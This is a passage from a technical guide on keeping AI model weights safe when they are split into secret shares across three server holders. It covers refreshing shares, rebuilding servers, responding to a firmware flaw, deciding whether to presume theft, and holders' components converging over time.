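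The holders therefore have to keep each seed secret from everyone outside the pair, use it once and delete it on both sides. They must generate every seed from fresh randomness, because a thief who knows one seed could calculate any later seed derived from it. *How to Withstand Mobile Virus Attacks, Revisited*, by Baron, El Defrawy and colleagues, notes that Ostrovsky and Yung's model assumes the attacker can neither predict nor reconstruct the random numbers a machine generates while it is clean. The connection also has to protect old messages, because deleting the seeds doesn't help if a thief can record the encrypted exchange and decrypt it later with a stolen long-term key.

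### Which attackers a refresh stops

Refreshing the shares defeats an attacker who breaks into the servers one at a time and loses access to the earlier ones. Herzberg and colleagues give the example of a secret that lasts five years. With weekly refreshes, the attacker has one week, instead of five years, to break into enough servers. Weekly refreshes are little help against a shared flaw that lets an attacker into every server within an hour. An intruder who is on a server during a refresh sees the old and new shares, so Herzberg and colleagues count that server as compromised in the periods before and after the refresh.

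The attacker must also be gone. Ostrovsky and Yung assume that a restart from read-only memory removes the intruder, and Herzberg and colleagues make a similar assumption. Real intruders can be much harder to remove. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), which covers investigations by Google's incident response company Mandiant, reports that intruders in espionage cases stayed for a median of 122 days. A backdoor called BRICKSTORM, which attackers installed on network devices, often survived restarts and standard clean-ups, and some victims had it for nearly 400 days. An attacker who stays at A for four months will still be there for several monthly refreshes and will receive a new share each time.

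Holders should rebuild a server before they refresh its share. *TEE-Assisted Recovery and Upgrades for Long-Running BFT Services* (Messadi, Gerber and colleagues, 2025) describes Naboris, a system that does the rebuilding on a timer. It replaces a service's protected virtual machines one at a time with new ones that have the latest patches and new keys. When a machine's turn comes, the others exclude it, so an intruder can't avoid the rebuild by staying silent. They let the replacement join only after it presents an attestation report with the current value of a counter, which proves that it is new.

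Naboris keeps identical copies of a service running and does not handle secret shares, so a builder would have to combine it with a share refresh. The new virtual machine starts on the same physical server, so an implant in the BMC or the board's firmware survives the replacement. Messadi and colleagues also don't protect against attacks on the TEE itself. Holders need a slower cycle for those layers, such as checking the flash chips from outside every few months.

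Once an attacker has obtained enough shares from one refresh period to reconstruct the weights, refreshing the shares cannot undo the theft, and training a new model still leaves the attacker with the old one.

### When a new flaw affects two of the three holders

Suppose a researcher publishes a flaw that lets attackers take over a BMC through the network. A and B have the affected firmware, C has another product, and an attacker needs all three shares. The holders can respond in this order:

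1. **Stop serving.** All three holders stop the model, and the owner's key server stops releasing decryption keys. C stops as well, because its share may now be the only one that the attacker lacks.
2. **Isolate.** A and B cut every network connection, including the management network, but leave the power on. C blocks all connections from A and B.
3. **Preserve evidence.** A and B copy the contents of memory, which a restart would erase, and then read the flash chips with an external device. They also save the logs of logins, restarts, key releases and outgoing traffic.
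4. **Rebuild.** Technicians write trusted firmware to the chips with an external device or install new boards, because an infected BMC can fake its own update. They then reinstall everything above the firmware and replace all keys and passwords.
5. **Refresh.** Once A and B are clean, all three holders refresh their shares and destroy the old ones. A refresh before the rebuild would only give the intruder new shares.
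6. **Decide whether to presume theft.** The owner does this before the service restarts.

Inside Privacy's *CISA releases binding operational directive on prioritizing security updates based on risk* gives CISA's recommended timetable for federal agencies, counted from when CISA lists a flaw as exploited. Agencies should find the affected systems within 2 hours, save volatile data and install critical patches between 2 and 24 hours, and contain the affected systems between 6 and 24 hours. They should analyse the evidence within 48 hours and write a report within 72. CISA warns that hasty containment can destroy evidence or alert the attacker. A share holder should still isolate its servers first, because its main danger is that the attacker copies one more share, whereas an agency usually has services that people need.

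The evidence needs careful handling because a copy of a server's memory may contain the server's share or the key to it. If A and B sent their copies to the same forensic company, that company could end up with two shares. Each holder should keep its evidence encrypted and use a different team of investigators. The teams can exchange findings without exchanging the files.

If no fix exists, the holders must either accept an outage or use a workaround. According to Cybersecurity Dive, makers sometimes need more than three days to write a patch. A and B could permanently disconnect their BMCs and send a technician whenever a server needs attention, or they could switch to boards with different firmware.

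### Whether to presume that the weights are gone

An attacker may have used the flaw before the patch was installed, so in the most serious cases CISA (2026) requires agencies to check whether one got in earlier. The owner has to check this for each refresh period since the flaw became usable, which may have been well before it was announced.

| Holders with the flaw | Shares needed | What the attacker could have | Starting assumption |
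|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | All three | Two shares, which are useless without C's share from the same period | No theft, if C's records show no break-in |
| A and B | Any two | The weights | Theft, unless the records rule it out |
| A, B and C | Two or three | The weights | Theft, unless the records rule it out |

Good records can sometimes rule out theft. They might show that nobody could reach the BMCs through the closed management network, or that a holder sent out far less than 8 terabytes in the whole period. Low outbound traffic doesn't rule out theft if the attacker could have taken a short key or seed and had another way to get the encrypted share. Kutscher warns that companies keeping logs for only 90 days can't reconstruct long intrusions. Holders should keep logs for at least two years, on a machine that the servers can only add records to.

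An owner who presumes the weights were stolen can still run the model, but has to plan as if others were running it too. The stolen copy will lack any safeguards that exist only on the owner's servers, such as filters for dangerous requests.

### When all three holders have the flaw

The order changes because no clean holder is left to keep the attacker from the weights. The holders now disconnect their servers before doing anything else, including checking whether anyone has used the flaw. The attacker may already have two shares and be copying the third, which can take hours. If the holders disconnect in the first hour, they may save the weights.

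Preserving evidence becomes more important than restoring service quickly, because only the evidence can overturn the presumption of theft. All three holders should finish copying the evidence before any of them starts to rebuild.

During the rebuild, the owner should replace the flawed component with a different product at one or more holders, depending on the threshold. If all three install the same patch, the next flaw found in the patched component will again affect all of them.

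The refresh comes last and needs all three holders to be clean. If getting them clean takes too long, the owner can split the weights again from an offline copy and send the shares to new servers. This avoids the suspect machines, but it puts the complete weights back on the splitting machine, and the holders still have to destroy the old shares.

### How different holders become alike

Responding to an emergency can leave the holders with more components in common. If holder A's board fails and the only one in stock is the model holder B uses, A will probably install it. Other changes happen slowly and may not involve any decision by a holder. When Nvidia bought the network card maker Mellanox in 2020, any holder that had chosen Mellanox to avoid depending on Nvidia lost that separation, even though its hardware stayed the same.

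| Sign | What may have become common | What the owner should do |
|---|---|---|
| One supplier buys another, or two merge | Signing keys, update servers and, later, code | Record the new owner on the day of the deal and ask whether the keys remain separate |
| A holder replaces its old servers | BMC firmware, especially as more makers adopt OpenBMC | Compare the new model with the other holders' inventories before the order |
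| A driver or library starts to support every holder's chips | One code base where there were three | Keep the separate versions, and pay for their upkeep |
| A holder makes an emergency replacement | Any part of the server | Set an end date, such as 30 days, and store spare parts of each holder's own kind |
| A holder moves to another cloud or data centre | Administrators, the hypervisor and physical access | Treat it as a new holder and repeat all the checks |
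| All holders hire the same contractor or install the same security program | Logins with administrator rights | Require different companies |

Holders can easily overlook security programs as a source of shared flaws because they install them for protection. Many of these programs run with full rights and update themselves on every machine within hours. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. A malicious update sent the same way could have read the memory of all those computers.

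The owner can catch most of these changes by rerunning the cut set calculation every month and after every incident, using data from the machines rather than the holders' purchase records. The owner should watch the size of the smallest cut set. If it falls from two components to one, the holders should stop serving until one of them has replaced the common part.
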